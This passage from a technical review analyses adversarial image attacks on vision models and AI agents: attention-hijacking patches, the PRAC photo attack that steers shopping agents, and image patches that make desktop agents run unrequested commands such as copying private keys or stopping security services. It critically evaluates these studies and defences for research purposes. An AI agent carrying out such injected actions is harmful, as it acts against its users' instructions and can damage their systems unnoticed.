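| Fu and colleagues, any pixel values | Accuracy left | DeiT-small: 6.3% | ResNet50: 24.0% |
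| Fu and colleagues, budget of 8/255 | Accuracy left | DeiT-small: 66.8% | ResNet50: 51.2% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues, corner | Accuracy left | DeiT-B: 13.1% | ResNet50: 49.0% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues, centre | Accuracy left | DeiT-B: 11.7% | ResNet50: 31.1% |

With unrestricted pixels, the transformer was weaker in all of these comparisons, but the size of the gap depends on the patch's position. Moving the patch from the corner to the centre worsened ResNet50's result by about 18 points and hardly changed DeiT-B's. Gu and colleagues found that ResNets were more vulnerable at the centre even in photographs whose objects were in the corners, so this weakness comes from the architecture. Pixels near the edge affect fewer of a convolutional network's units. A test that always puts the patch in the corner therefore makes convolutional networks look more robust than they are.

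Fu and colleagues found the transformer more robust to faint changes (8/255), but Gu and colleagues found it less robust. The training recipe may explain the difference, since Fu and colleagues used published ResNets. Their selection of positions probably contributed too, because it lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about 8 points in one test and DeiT-small's by only about 1. Fu and colleagues also found that convolutional networks became the less robust ones when they spread a fixed number of changed pixels over many squares. Neither architecture is therefore more robust in general. Transformers do seem more vulnerable to a small, dense patch, the kind an attacker could print. But neither is a safe choice, since four optimised squares covering about 2% of the image fooled DeiT-small every time and ResNet50 87.2% of the time.

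Gu and colleagues attribute the transformers' weakness to attention, and their evidence varies in strength. Their maps show more attention on the patch after an attack, but this is only a correlation. The correlation is also modest in one of their measurements, where the pixel with the greatest influence on the correct label lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small, compared with 0.17% on ResNet50.

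They got stronger evidence by intervening: they divided every score by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly. In the example above, T = 2 would reduce the patch's share from 99% to about 42%. This made transformers more robust and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images. An adaptive attacker could raise the patch's score further, as far as the pixel values allow. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes a more elaborate defence that also works on tokens.

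A single patch fooled Mixer, a network that cuts images into squares but has no attention, on about 31% of images, about as often as it fooled a ResNet. So cutting an image into squares doesn't by itself create the weakness.

### Lining the patch up with the grid

In most of these tests the patch exactly covers one of the model's squares. An attacker with a printed patch can't ensure this, because a small camera movement shifts the patch relative to the grid. A one-pixel shift moves a column of the patch into the neighbouring square, and the model then multiplies every remaining pixel by a different learned weight. When Gu and colleagues shifted optimised patches by one pixel, the patches fooled DeiT-tiny in 2.5% of cases and DeiT-small in 0.3%. After a 16-pixel shift, which lined the patches up with the next square, the rates were 29% and 8.4%. Gu and colleagues call aligned patches highly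 effective after such a shift, but 8.4% is far below the 61.5% measured on DeiT-small before the patches moved.

The attacker's main obstacle is not knowing where the patch will be, and the grid matters less once the position is known. Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions that could straddle several squares, and these still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images.

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, addressed that uncertainty by training a small network to generate a patch while pasting its output at random positions in many images. The resulting patch pushes the model towards one chosen label, even on photographs it was not made for. ViT-B gave that label 6.7% of the time with a 48×48 patch, 69.6% with 64×64 and 97.1% with 80×80. Shao also printed patches, photographed them next to objects with a phone, and reported that they still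 worked.

This shows that the grid doesn't protect transformers, but the attack needs a much larger patch. The 80×80 patch covers about 13% of the image, compared with 0.5% for an aligned square. Shao's attack also doesn't use an attention loss, and a patch that large may succeed just because it is the most convincing object in the picture. The results also complicate the case against global attention. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as convolutional networks in Gu and colleagues' tests, but it was more vulnerable than ViT-B to Shao's patches, which succeeded against it 59.5% of the time at 48×48.

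The same caution applies to more realistic patches. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, optimised patches for clothing while simulating creases in the fabric. They tested four transformers that classify pictures as showing a person or not. The models misclassified 40.04% to 99.97% of the pictures with people. But the patches were 30–60% of the image size and landed at random positions, so they could cover much of the person. Without a plain patch of the same size as a control, these figures can't show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern, let alone from attention.

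### Detectors that read only a few positions

Many newer detectors use deformable attention instead of comparing every query with every key. The network uses each token's own features to choose a few positions to read, often four, and to set a weight for each. No single key can then attract every query, and the calculation with 196 tokens doesn't apply.

In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) confirmed that patches in the style of Attention-Fool did little to the detector Deformable DETR, even when they were larger. They then attacked the model's choice of which positions each token reads from. In one version, a source patch makes tokens all over the image read from a target patch, whose pixels the attacker has optimised to cause errors. This reduced average precision to 0% while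 altering less than 1% of the image. Patches that only redirected the reading positions and raised their weights also worked, but they had to be larger. Because the test set had just 40 images and the attack needs white-box access, the 0% result is better evidence that the weakness exists than of its extent.

Jayasundara and colleagues changed the whole image, rather than adding a patch, by up to 8/255 so that the tokens on detected objects spread their attention wrongly, for example equally over all positions. The optimised change reduced DETR to 0.97 mAP, compared with 39.9 under random noise of the same strength. DINO with a Swin-L network, a detector that uses deformable attention, fell from 56.8 to 1.44. Four very different target patterns for attention all reduced DETR to below 3, and the researchers conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself.

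That conclusion seems premature. The attack alters the objects' own pixels, and it can change attention only by changing features that the detector also uses to compute values. Damaged features could hide the objects even if attention stayed normal, which would also explain why different patterns worked about equally well. Running the detector with the attacked attention weights and clean values would test this. DETR's results under Attention-Fool are more convincing on this point because the patch was in a corner and restoring one token undid most of the damage.

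### When high attention has no effect

Attention often concentrates on a few tokens even without an attacker. These tokens, called attention sinks, attract many queries whatever their content. In vision transformers they often lie on plain background, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Sinks form partly because each query's attention weights must sum to one, even when a head has nothing useful to add. Attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero barely changes the head's output.

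Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found such null sinks in the image model DINOv2, mainly in its early and middle layers. In deeper layers they found broadcast sinks, whose values are of normal size and add the same content to every token. Both kinds produce the same bright stripe on an attention map, but they responded differently when the model was edited. Setting a null sink's value to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image. Giving a null sink an ordinary value disrupted that representation, as did removing a broadcast sink's contribution.

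An attention map of a patched image is ambiguous in the same way. If a patch took 99% of the attention and had a value vector near zero, the head would output almost nothing. If the value vector were large, the head would add the same content to every token. Either effect could make the model miss objects, and the maps that Lovisotto and colleagues published don't show which one occurred.

Some models include registers, extra tokens without image content that can serve as sinks. Fesser and colleagues found that registers drew most of the attention that had gone to other sinks, but acted as the same two kinds of sink. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a way to remove the unusually large tokens associated with sinks by editing the neurons that create them. Neither change prevents an attacker from optimising a patch to get a higher attention score than a register.

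A token can dominate the attention map yet have almost no influence on the answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten VLMs in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. In seven, a few image tokens outside the object in question received between about a quarter and four-fifths of the attention on the image. Their keys pointed in the same direction as the key of an attention sink in the text. When the researchers gave this key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image, compared with at most 9% for a random key of the same length. The direction of the key therefore causes the attention, much as in Attention-Fool.

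But when Zhang and colleagues removed that direction from the sinks' keys, the answers barely changed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, sinks had held 66% of the attention on the image, and accuracy was 73% both before and after the edit. The freed attention went back to the text sink, and attention on the object stayed about the same. An attacker who optimised a patch only to attract attention in such a model might succeed without changing its answers, unless the patch took attention away from the object or its value vectors affected the output. Gemma-4 was an exception, because most of its layers can't reach the text sink and the model uses what its image sinks contain.

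Robot models have attention sinks too. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot policy whose attention fell on the same grid cells in every frame from all three cameras, regardless of what the cameras showed. The cause was a few abnormally large position vectors, one about 14 times the average length. After the developers added registers and other sinks, the attention map for a popcorn task followed the bag that the robot was reaching for. The before and after maps come from different models on different tasks, so they illustrate the change but don't show that it improved the robot's actions or its resistance to patches.

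Attackers have also tried to create sinks in a model's text output. These sinks are tokens, often punctuation or articles, that attract a lot of attention from the tokens after them. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed that VLMs tend to describe things that aren't in the image after such tokens, and they optimised images to produce more of them. The share of sentences with invented content rose by up to 10.90%, and the attack transferred to commercial models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The link between sinks and invented content was first observed as a correlation. The attack doesn't fully establish that sinks are the cause, because it changes the model's internal representations as well as its attention.

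## A product photo that makes a shopping agent choose it

A patch that attracts a model's attention often changes its answer in online shopping, although the work on attention sinks showed that such patches do not always have this effect. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes PRAC, an attack in which a seller slightly alters one product photo so that computer-use agents choose that product over its rivals. The attack only changes which of several legitimate options the agent picks, so a user who asks for a T-shirt still gets one, and nothing the agent does looks wrong.

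### What the seller controls

The test shop shows five products of the same category in a row. The seller controls one photo, which covers 6.7% of the page, and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The seller knows the shop's layout but not where the photo will appear or which products will surround it. PRAC also requires white-box access to the agent's model, which anyone can get for open models such as Qwen3-VL.

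Seip and Hein attacked four open models with 40 product photos from ten categories of clothing and accessories. For each system prompt, they showed every photo five times in each position, next to rivals that they had not used in the optimisation. The agent had already opened a browser, gone to the shop and searched for the category, and the screenshots of those steps were still in its input. A trial succeeded if the agent's text named the target product or its click landed on it. Each trial ended at that choice, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would complete the purchase.

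### Aiming at attention instead of a click

An attacker wants the model to output a click on the target, but the right coordinates depend on where the photo appears. The attacker can instead optimise the photo so that the model writes a sentence recommending the product by name. Seip and Hein tested this output-text attack for comparison. PRAC uses a similar sentence, but only to measure where the model's attention goes while it produces those words.

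Take one output token and one attention head. Let P be the image tokens that overlap the target photo, and V all the image tokens of the screenshot. The ratio is

r = (attention on P) / (attention on V)

PRAC maximises the average of log r over output tokens, heads, layers, the five positions and changing sets of rival products. The average includes only the output tokens with the most attention on the screenshot and the heads that give it more than 5% of their attention.

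Suppose an output token gives 50% of its attention to the screenshot and the rest to text. If 3% of its total attention goes to the target photo, the photo's share of the screenshot attention, r, is 0.03/0.50 = 0.06. If the attack raises the 3% to 10.5% and the screenshot still gets 50%, r rises to 0.21. Seip and Hein measured a similar rise in the average r, from 6.4% to 21.2%. Before the attack, the photo therefore got about as much attention as its share of the page would suggest.

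The ratio suits this setting because it does not refer to coordinates. When the photo moves from first place to fifth, P moves with it and the attacker's goal stays the same.

The logarithm favours attacks that work on many heads at once. Suppose two heads both start at r = 0.06. Raising one of them to 0.50 gives a higher mean r (0.28) than raising both to 0.21 (0.21). But the mean of log r is −1.75 in the first case and −1.56 in the second, so the second scores higher under PRAC's objective. The logarithm also strengthens the gradient at the start, when r is small. If all the photo's matching scores rise together, the slope of r is r(1 − r), or about 0.06 when r is 0.06, whereas the slope of log r is 1 − r, or 0.94. Attention-Fool avoids the same weak gradients by acting before the softmax.

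The optimisation runs for 500 steps at one random position, then for 2,500 steps that average the gradients from all five positions and replace one rival every 50 steps. Near the end, the attacker collects several versions of the photo and keeps the one that agents most often choose over new rivals.

### How often agents chose the target

With PRAC, the agents chose the target in 83.7% of trials, compared with 20.7% for clean photos and 61.1% for the attack on the output text. Like PRAC, that attack averaged over positions and changed the rivals, so PRAC's advantage probably comes mostly from its objective. PRAC's success ranged from 64.4% on EvoCUA to 98.9% on Kimi-VL, both with prompts that asked for an action without reasoning. Writing "Choose this product" on the photo worked in 35.5% of trials.

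The agents were not choosing at random, even though the clean result is close to one in five. With the action-only prompts, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL almost always took the first product in the row. PRAC largely overrode this preference. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) found a similar problem with pictures of shop shelves, where a model's choice reflected the product's position and letter label as well as the product itself.

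The averages exclude trials in which the agent made no clear choice. These were rare for most models, but with one group of prompts EvoCUA made no clear choice in 38% of clean trials and 30% of attacked ones. If the attack had failed in every excluded attacked trial and the agent had chosen the target in every excluded clean trial, PRAC's advantage for EvoCUA with those prompts would almost disappear. Under the same assumptions, the advantage would still be at least 27 percentage points in every other combination of model and prompt group.

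A second test used a copy of a booking site with eight London listings in two rows. Each listing showed a price, a rating and a room type, and its photo covered a smaller part of the page than in the first test. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent chose the target.

| Model | Clean | Attack on output text | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8.8% | 42.1% | 89.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 9.8% | 17.3% | 25.5% |
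| Kimi-VL | 13.9% | 42.1% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA | 12.4% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| Mean | 11.2% | 31.3% | 50.5% |

On the booking site, Qwen3-VL was about as vulnerable as in the shop, but GLM-4.6V's rate fell from around 80% to 25.5%. The test can't show why, because the booking site had smaller photos, more positions and more informative listings than the shop. The test also used only ten target listings. Seip and Hein had deliberately left prices out of the shop, so the agents there had little to compare except photos and product names. Real shops usually show prices and ratings, so the booking site represents them better.

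The attack also works better when the photo is optimised with the agent's earlier steps in the input. Seip and Hein tested this on Qwen3-VL with 12 photos by leaving those steps out of the optimisation but keeping them in the agent's input during the trials. Success fell from 98.6% to 80.7% with the prompt used in the optimisation, and from 86.0% to 60.0% with the action-only prompts. An attacker therefore benefits from predicting how the agent will reach the page. This was easy in these tests because the steps followed a fixed script in which only the product category changed, but real browsing histories vary more. The wording of the user's request mattered much less, and four other versions changed PRAC's average success by about one point at most.

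### Does attention explain the choice?

PRAC's altered photo might make its own product seem better, or it might draw the model's attention away from the other four products. Only the second would change how the model perceives things outside the photo, as a remote patch does.

Seip and Hein ranked the five products by the attention they received. On clean pages, the product the agent chose had an average rank between 1.43 and 2.19, depending on the model. If attention and choice were unrelated, the average would be 3. Under PRAC, the chosen product's average rank was between 1.03 and 1.30. Attention predicts choice even without an attack, and the attack shifts attention and choice together.

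This is still a correlation because the altered pixels change both the model's attention and the content it processes, as in the attacks on detectors. PRAC did better than the attack on the output text, even though it never optimised for a recommendation. That result is suggestive, but it shows only that attention is a good target for the optimiser, not that rival products lose because the model overlooks them.

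### Two earlier attacks on agents' choices

Seip and Hein compared PRAC with two earlier attacks, Chameleon and TRAP. The earlier attacks' results in the shop test look very different from their published results, mainly because the papers use different measures of success.

| Attack | Result in its own paper | What counted as success there | Target chosen in the shop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 16.6% to 50.1%, depending on the model | The agent's output exactly matched a command to open the attacker's web address | 31.1% |
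| TRAP | 100% on three models | The agent chose the image more than 25% of the time from a set of four | 17.6% |
| PRAC | 83.7% | The agent chose the target product | 83.7% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed Chameleon, an attack for pages whose content keeps changing, in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. They used a language model to build templates of six real websites, filled them with thousands of real items, and optimised an uploaded image across the resulting screenshots. One part of the loss rewards the exact command the attacker wants, and the other is the average attention outside the image divided by the average attention inside it. In a trial on a copy of a music site, an agent that was supposed to open the first playlist went to a promotional page instead.

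The attention term helped Chameleon only moderately. Without it, average success fell from 50.1% to 42.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.6% to 28.0% on OS-Atlas. Replacing the simulated pages with 100 screenshots collected by hand reduced success more, to 34.0% and 16.7%.

The 31.1% in the shop test is not a fair measure of the original attack. Chameleon's own tests allowed changes of up to 32/255, four times the limit in the shop test. Seip and Hein also replaced the simulated websites with random rival products in random positions, and changed the goal from opening an address to recommending a product. They attribute the weak result to the rivals and positions changing at every step, which gave the optimiser no consistent direction.

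TRAP needs no access to the model's weights. Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, used an image generator to redraw a picture to match flattering descriptions such as "luxury". They showed it to a model beside three other pictures, in 100 random orders. A picture that the model chose in 30 of the 100 trials would count as a full success. If the model chose every redrawn picture that often, TRAP's success rate would be 100%, whereas Seip and Hein's way of counting would give 30%. Kang and colleagues report that the success rate stayed high when they raised the threshold for success, so the model probably chose the pictures in more than 30% of trials.

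In the shop, TRAP did slightly worse than clean photos. Seip and Hein explain that the redrawn products often looked unnatural. They also note that TRAP's original test was easier, because the model saw a plain strip of four pictures and answered with a letter, while in the shop it had to pick a product from a full web page.

### Which models the attack reaches

Needing white-box access is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because companies build agents by fine-tuning open models (training them further for a particular purpose). Seip and Hein tested whether photos optimised on the public base model transfer to four fine-tuned versions. These versions would choose a product with a clean photo about 20% of the time.

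| Fine-tuned model | Base model | Prompts with reasoning, base → fine-tuned | Action-only prompts, base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% → 93.3% | 80.8% → 80.0% |
| SEA-LION-VL | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% → 94.0% | 80.8% → 82.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | GLM-4.6V | 78.8% → 79.2% | 78.1% → 80.7% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL | 94.4% → 57.8% | 80.8% → 35.0% |

The attack lost almost no effectiveness on three of the models but a great deal on Cosmos-Reason2, which shares its base with two of the others. Seip and Hein suggest the loss depends on how much fine-tuning changes the base model. A seller who doesn't know how a company trained its agent therefore can't be sure the photo will work.

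Knowing the base model seems to be essential. Seip and Hein optimised photos on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together and tried them on two small proprietary models, where PRAC had almost no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the target in about 25% of trials, compared with 21% to 24% for clean photos. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 18% to 19%, slightly less often than with clean photos.

The optimisation may also have to change as model architectures do. Only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B use softmax attention, and PRAC could target only those. Agents still chose the attacker's product in about 67% of trials, compared with about 24% when the photos were clean. The attack also worked on a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with a success rate between 71.5% and 80.3%.

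Closed models are vulnerable to other altered photos. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) changed images so that public image encoders, the parts of VLMs that process pictures, represented them as something else. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, these images also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and Grok 4.2. In one example, an assistant choosing among three luxury watches recommended the one the attacker wanted. The results may differ from PRAC's because many models represent the content of a picture in similar ways, while PRAC depends on the attention patterns of a particular language model.

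Seip and Hein are more pessimistic about such transfer. They tried an older attack that alters a photo to bring its representation in public encoders closer to phrases such as "well-designed T-Shirt", and it did no better than clean photos. They conclude that these encoders' representations do not transfer to the models in the shop. The attack's goal may be a better explanation, since making a photo resemble a different object is probably easier than making it resemble an abstract compliment.

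### Defences

Seip and Hein first tried two defences that use only prompts. One is an instruction hierarchy, which tells the model to follow the system's and user's instructions over any text in images or on web pages. It lowered PRAC's success by only 0.2 to 7.5 points, which is unsurprising because the photo contains no instructions for the model to ignore.

The second defence asks the agent to reconsider its choice, which it does with the same model and the same altered photo. The attack's success rate fell from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL and from 75.4% to 62.3% on EvoCUA, but only by 4.2 points on Kimi-VL and 0.2 points on GLM-4.6V.

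Changing the image is much more effective unless the attacker has prepared for it. The next table shows the share of trials in which the agent chose the target when given the prompt used in the optimisation.

| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 82.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| Light blur | 58.1% | 55.1% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Stronger blur | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% |
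| JPEG compression, quality 90 | 26.3% | 24.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 21.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75, adaptive attacker | 53.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 45.1% |

Even mild JPEG compression removes most of the effect, an important limit on the main result because websites routinely compress the photos that sellers upload. An attacker who included compression in the optimisation regained part of the lost success, averaging 41.3%, which is about twice the clean rate but half of PRAC's usual success rate.

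Seip and Hein object that the changes that stop PRAC alter some pixels by far more than the attacker's limit of 8/255, but that limit exists to keep the attack hidden, and a defender doesn't need to hide changes. Their more serious objection is that blur and compression may make small text hard for an agent to read, though they did not measure this effect. A shop could avoid much of it by compressing only the product photos. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 to uploaded images cut Chameleon's success on one site from 60.75% to 11.84% on LLaVA-1.5, but it visibly degraded the photos.

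A filter that checks the agent's actions before they take effect has little evidence of an attack, because the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent clicks on one. Agents already choose the same product about a fifth of the time without an attack, so no single purchase is evidence of manipulation. Patches that trigger commands, by contrast, may cause actions that look suspicious in themselves.

An agent's choice is easier to check when the user has set a rule such as buying the cheaper item, because software can compare the prices on the page. The users in PRAC's tests asked for the best option, which gives a verifier no comparable fact. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested attacks on agents told to buy the cheaper of two items. Altering the expensive item's photo within a limit of 8/255 made one agent choose it in 82% of cases, compared with 4% for the clean photo. The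 attack also worked in 35% to 41% of cases on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simplified test that assumed the attacker knew the page layout. Adding a verification step before the agent acts and using more robust image encoders reduced the attack's success to below 10%, but also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean pages.

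## Image patches that make a desktop agent run commands

If an agent can run code, an attacker can do much more than influence which product it chooses. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered part of a desktop wallpaper, or of the picture in a social-media post, so that an agent whose screenshot included it wrote a short program the user had not asked for. They call the altered region a malicious image patch. One of their two target programs opens a pornographic website, and the other is meant to overload the computer's memory. The attacker needs white-box access to the agent's model but controls no part of the screen outside the patch.

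### What the patch has to survive

The agents ran in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment. Before the model receives a screenshot, a program called a screen parser finds the text, icons and pictures on it. The parser draws numbered boxes on the image and writes a list describing each element. The agent then shrinks the marked screenshot to the size the model accepts. The model receives this image with the parser's list, the user's request, standing instructions and a record of earlier steps. The text totals about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. The model replies with code, which the agent runs.

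Each of these stages can make a patch fail. A box drawn across the patch would cover some of its pixels, and the patch's altered pixels could lead the parser to find different elements. Because the parser provides no gradients, Aichberger and colleagues ran it first and then optimised the patch on the marked screenshot, in an area without boxes. They checked at intervals whether the parser had put a box there, and it never had.

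Shrinking the image blends neighbouring pixels. If the attack makes one pixel 20 steps brighter and its neighbour 20 steps darker, halving the image's size cancels both changes. The researchers therefore approximated the resizing step in the optimisation. They also rounded the pixel values after every update, because a screenshot stores whole numbers and would lose a change of 0.3.

The attacker then looks for the change δ that minimises the average, over many requests and screenshots, of

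−log P(program | text, resize(marked screenshot + δ))

The model writes the program one token at a time, so the probability of the whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The researchers stopped optimising when every token had a probability above 99%. The 33-token memory program therefore has a probability of at least 0.99³³, or about 72%, and the 52-token website program has a probability of at least about 59%.

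If a new screen lowered every token's probability to 95%, the chance of producing the two programs in full would be only 18% and 7%, respectively. An agent that always writes the most likely token (temperature 0) would still produce either program every time, but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities (temperature 1) usually would not.

### One screenshot or many

The wallpaper patch measured 1000×1000 pixels, about a seventh of the screen, and the patch in the post was slightly smaller. The perturbation budget was 25/255, about three times PRAC's, though in the wallpaper the changes faded towards the patch's corners. For each setting, Aichberger and colleagues used 12 requests and 12 screenshots for optimisation and another 12 of each for testing. The desktop icons moved or the posts below the patched one changed between screenshots, but the patch stayed in the same place.

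A trial counted as a success if the model's output matched the target program exactly. The table gives the results at temperature 1 for the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model.

| Patch and test | Wallpaper, memory | Wallpaper, website | Post, memory | Post, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screenshot, tested on the same request and screen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
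| One screenshot, new requests | 66% | 33% | 31% | 46% |
| One screenshot, new screens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Many screenshots, new requests and screens | 89% | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| Many screenshots, new parser as well | 36% | 24% | 29% | 71% |

Unlike the choice of a product, these successes can't be coincidences, since an agent would practically never write either program by chance.

The patch made from one screenshot failed completely when only the icons or the neighbouring posts changed, so its effect depended on the rest of the input. The test can't show whether the surrounding pixels or the parser's list mattered more, because moving an icon changes both.

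Optimising over all 144 combinations of request and screenshot solved most of this problem, but took 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps instead of 600 to 3,000. The remaining losses came mostly from new screens. For the memory program in the social-media post, the success rate was 90% on familiar inputs, 91% when only the requests were new, and 77% when only the screens were new.

The model's use of context doesn't explain why this attack works. The request, the icons and the earlier steps all make an ordinary next action more likely, and the patch has to produce the program despite them. The corner patch on YOLOv2, by contrast, seems to have partly exploited what the detector had learned about scenes. Optimising over many screens selects pixels whose effect depends less on their surroundings. Context does help explain why patches made from a single screenshot fail.

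The patches also worked less often in another test, where the agent's input included a record of its earlier steps. The agent started at an empty desktop and had to find a social-media site and summarise its latest content. With the patch on new screens, the attack's success rate at temperature 0 was 67% for the memory program and 42% for the website program, compared with 100% for both without that history. At temperature 1 the rates were 45% and 38%, but the agent failed to reach the site in four out of five runs at that setting, so these figures probably rest on very few histories. That failure rate also suggests that a usable agent would run at a lower temperature, where the patches usually worked better.

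Aichberger and colleagues assumed that the patched post always came first in the feed. Zhang and colleagues, who designed Chameleon, re-tested the attack on simulated websites where both the image's position and the content around it changed. Its average success rate was between 5.8% and 11.1%, depending on the model. The comparison is rough because they used their own implementation, different models and a different target command, but it suggests that 12 variations of one layout fall far short of the variety of a real website.

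### Only on the models it was made for

A single patch can work on several models if the attacker optimises it for all of them. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, which took about 74,000 steps, and it succeeded in more than 90% of trials on each, even at temperature 1. It never succeeded on a fourth version, the 90-billion-parameter base model, even though they had optimised it for the instruction-tuned version of that model.

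PRAC's photos usually transferred better than the malicious patch did to close relatives of the models they were made for. This may be partly because PRAC only has to influence a choice between products, while the patch has to make the model output dozens of exact tokens.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, even a one-in-a-million success rate would compromise hundreds of systems. That would follow if every agent had a small chance of being hijacked by the patch, but in their results the patch nearly always works on some models and never on others. The number of victims would then depend on how many people run an agent on a targeted model and come across the patch. The researchers also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the patch, spreading it like a computer worm, but they leave this for future work.

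### From the right text to a changed computer

The success rates for malicious image patches measure the text that the agent outputs. *AgentHijack: Visual Patch Attacks on Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) followed similar attacks until the computer's files or services changed. Another 2026 paper, *AgentHijack: Benchmarking Computer Use Agent Robustness to Common Environment Corruptions* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues), shares the name but involves no attacker. It adds nine everyday disturbances, such as lost network connections and changes of screen resolution, to a standard set of desktop tasks.

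The study of visual patches used a 700×500-pixel picture on a web page to try to make an agent open a terminal and enter the attacker's command. The attacker's 15 goals included copying a private key, changing a configuration file and stopping a security service. Each of five open models was tested on 120 cases, covering every combination of the 15 goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks. All the tests ran on isolated machines.

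Liu, Sun and colleagues measured success at three stages. The target-string rate (T-ASR) is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the attacker's full command. The action-parser rate (TAPR) is the share in which the agent's software also accepts the output as the intended action, which is to open a terminal and enter the command. The end-to-end rate (E2E-ASR) is the share in which a later check of the computer confirms the damage, for example by finding the copied key.

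| Model | Cases | Target text produced | Action accepted | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 120 | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 120 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 120 | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 120 | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 600 | 507 (84.5%) | 282 (47.0%) | 122 (20.3%) |

Of the 478 failed attempts, 93 never produced the text, 225 produced the text but not an acceptable action, and 160 got past the parser but did not achieve the goal.

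A single success rate would be misleading because the ranking of the models depends on the stage. UI-TARS looks the most vulnerable if one counts text and the safest if one counts damage. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes, and without it the overall rate falls from 20.3% to 11.5%. The 75–90% rate for malicious image patches is most comparable to the 84.5% in this table. Fewer of those attacks might fail at later stages, because the patches make the agent output a complete program that it can run in one step, but Aichberger and colleagues did not report a rate for completed damage.

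### Where the attempts were lost

Aguvis often wrote the command in the wrong form, surrounding it with explanations or giving only fragments of it. UI-TARS tended to click in the wrong place or repeat actions. Other attempts failed after the parser had accepted the action, for example because the wrong window was active when the agent typed or because the steps came in an unstable order.

The parser probably doesn't account for all 225 attempts lost at that stage. Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the text measure as partly a result of offline validation on saved screenshots, whereas the later measures come from live web pages. A browser may crop, compress or slightly shift a picture, which the researchers name as a cause of failure. Part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% may therefore come from the change from saved screenshots to live pages.

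Their account also doesn't fully explain EvoCUA's results. They say it often kept inspecting the page instead of starting the malicious action, which could explain the attempts lost before the parser. But the largest drop came after the parser, when 60 accepted actions led to only 8 changes to the computer.

A control experiment showed that the patches were sensitive to position. A patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training, but failed in all 96 trials at eight other positions around it. Random patches did not reliably produce the text, and harmless pictures did not trigger the attack, so the optimised pixels mattered.

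The patches probably depend on position because the researchers optimised them at one fixed spot, since PRAC trained on five positions and worked at all of them. This dependence is a serious limit in practice because a small change in layout or scrolling could disable the patch. The researchers also controlled both pages, a project site and a local copy of a Chinese developers' blog. They optimised every patch on the model it attacked and did not test whether patches transfer between models.

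The user tasks may have made the attack easier. All four, such as recording the installed version of Python, already required the agent to open a terminal, which is half of the action the attacker wanted. A request to summarize a web page would give the agent no reason to open one. A comparison with tasks that need no terminal would show how much this helped the attacker.

Successful attacks can be hard to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for, so someone who checked only whether it had finished that task would have seen nothing wrong.

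### Aiming at the part of the output that counts

An attack can avoid the losses after the text stage. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, an attack designed around the agent's software as well as its model. The attack is meant to make the agent click the attacker's listing, such as one for a product or a babysitter, and an attempt counts as a success only if the browser carries out the click.

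The web agents in WebMirage's tests choose from a list of labelled page elements. An element's label can change if the page loads in a different order, so a patch that always makes the model answer "C" could promote a rival's product instead of the attacker's. During optimisation, WebMirage rebuilds the list for each simulated page and targets whichever label the attacker's product has there.

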